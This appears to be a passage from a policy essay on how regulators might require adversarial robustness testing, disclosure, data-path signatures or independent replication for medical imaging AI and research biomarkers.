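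Models can perform badly without an attacker, in ways that a PGD test would not detect. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of ten pathology foundation models by De Jong and colleagues. The outputs of nine of these models could be used to predict which medical centre a slide had come from, with 93% to 99% accuracy. A classifier built on such a model may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the cancer.

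Few companies seem ready to notice such failures after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for monitoring after deployment. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

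These needs compete only partly with attack tests. Abulibdeh and colleagues want a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. An attack test reuses scans the company already has, so dropping it would not pay for a trial. The tests may still compete for reviewers' time and companies' patience, which are scarcer. The review *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* reports that clinical validation is already slow and expensive.

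A pass mark would increase the competition between robustness testing and clinical evidence. A company that retrained its model to reach the mark would be left with some clinical evidence that described the old model. If a regulator could add only one requirement, it should be evidence on patient outcomes, because ordinary errors can affect any patient and attacks appear to be rare.

### Four possible rules

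People who call for mandatory testing often don't say what should happen after the test. This matters a great deal for a model that is accurate on unaltered scans but scores 0% under attack.

| Rule | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Test and disclose | The company can sell it, and buyers can see the 0% |
| Test with a pass mark | The company cannot sell it until the score improves |
| Test only where incentives or autonomy are high | The company has to test it if it decides insurance claims, but perhaps not if a radiologist checks every output |
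| Secure the data path instead | The company can sell it untested, and hospitals check that nobody has altered the scans |

Gabriel and Yusuf favour disclosure and propose publishing an "Adversarial Robustness Map". Of the options, disclosure depends least on the quality of the tests, because a buyer can treat the published score as an upper estimate. Attackers would learn little from the score, since they can already assume that an undefended model is fragile. The bigger risk is that buyers misread it. A hospital might reject an accurate model over a weakness that no one could exploit there, or trust a high score that came from a weak attack. A useful disclosure would therefore describe the test in full and give the accuracy on unaltered scans next to the score.

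Support for a pass mark comes mostly from security researchers. Gerhart and Iyangar's certification scheme would need one. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends using evidence on robustness to support third-party certification with minimum acceptable thresholds. Others want mandatory tests without specifying a threshold. Abtahi and colleagues propose that companies include adversarial testing in their applications to regulators. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) calls on the EU and the FDA to write explicit robustness requirements into their laws or guidelines.

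None of them explains how to choose the threshold, and the break-even example shows why that is hard. The right threshold depends on how often attacks happen, how harmful they are and how much accuracy the developer has to give up, all of which vary by use.

The main attraction of a rule that varies with the use is that different uses can need different tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on standards for the EU's AI Act, compares two studies of disease detection in medical images. In one, researchers tested a model against several kinds of attack, because tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology. In the other, they tested a chest X-ray model on data from a different population. Both studies compared the AUC before and after the change, but the first measured robustness to attack and the second measured robustness to a change in population.

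Xian and colleagues want regulators to mandate a *robustness specification*, a list of the conditions under which a product has to keep working. Their sample specification for software that drafts MRI reports has ten items, including scanners from the four largest vendors, common imaging artefacts, typing errors in the request and images that aren't MRI scans at all. They argue that attack tests cover many situations that would never arise in practice and don't guarantee that the test images are realistic.

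The ten-item list is a better plan for accidents than a general perturbation test. However, none of its items covers noise computed to fool the model, and an attacker will look for whatever the list leaves out. Xian and colleagues accept that both kinds of test can be used together, so the simplest fix is to add an attack item to the list wherever someone has a reason to attack.

Where that is depends on whether the person who supplies the image gains from a wrong answer and whether anyone checks the answer before it takes effect. If an insurer's melanoma classifier approves claims automatically, whoever submits the image can gain from a wrong answer, and no one checks it first. With the fatty-liver tool at the University of Pennsylvania, the hospital gains nothing from a wrong reading, and a radiologist can check the outlines.

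The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's proposed risk scale for generative AI, which is based on autonomy and consequences, and wants the scale to account for any review by a qualified person before the output influences care. Who would profit from an error is not a factor in either version. The melanoma classifier might therefore rank low, because an unnecessary mole removal rarely does serious harm, even though few medical models give people a stronger motive to cheat. Software that only decides on payment may not count as a medical device, in which case insurance regulators would have to impose the duty to test.

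Finlayson and colleagues propose using hashes to secure the data path, which fits Eykholt and colleagues' advice to defend the system. Digital signatures are a stronger version of this. They do not reduce accuracy, and they also detect inserted tumours, which no test of the model can do. They fail when the attacker controls the camera, as the dermatologist does, or owns the data, as the trial sponsor does. Attack tests are most useful in those same cases, so a regulator could reasonably require signatures in hospitals and attack tests for models that decide on payments or trial results.

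### A different requirement for research biomarkers

For a research biomarker, such as a connectome score that predicts depression, the argument fails at a different premise, that someone has a motive to attack the model. These models are just as vulnerable, and the harm would be a false finding that other researchers build on. But hardly anyone has a reason to fool a finished research model, because no treatment or payment depends on its output. The person who prepares the data does have a motive, but an enhancement attack makes a model look *more* robust in a perturbation test. Requiring that test would therefore give someone who manipulated the data another favorable result to publish.

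Replication suits the problem better. Suppose a laboratory reports that its score tells depressed patients from healthy volunteers with 80% accuracy, when the true figure is 50%. An independent team scans 100 new people, half of them patients, and applies the published model. The team should find an accuracy of about 50%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, which is far enough from 80% to show that the claim does not hold for these people. Exposing a smaller lie takes a larger sample. If the laboratory claims 65% and the true figure is 55%, the team needs about 400 people to reduce the margin to 5 points.

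Recomputing the connectomes from signed scans needs no new volunteers, but unlike replication, it cannot reveal that the laboratory left out inconvenient participants or got its result by chance.

Replication studies are rare in brain-based prediction, so the premise that people won't replicate their results voluntarily holds at least as well here as it does for companies. But requiring replication of every model would be wasteful, because many published models never influence a decision, and a small laboratory could not pay for 400 extra scans. It makes more sense to require replication when someone first relies on the biomarker, for instance when a company wants to use it to choose patients for a trial. Meanwhile, funders could require laboratories to keep signed raw scans so that the check is still possible years later.

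Perturbation tests become relevant again if a biomarker serves as the endpoint of a drug trial, because the sponsor then gains from a wrong output and may control the scans. Since a trial compares average scores, the tester should measure how far a barely visible change can move the average, rather than the usual share of diagnoses that an attack can flip. If the drug counts as a success when it improves the average score by two points, and an attack can shift that average by ten, the regulator should accept the endpoint only if someone other than the sponsor has had custody of the scans since they were captured.
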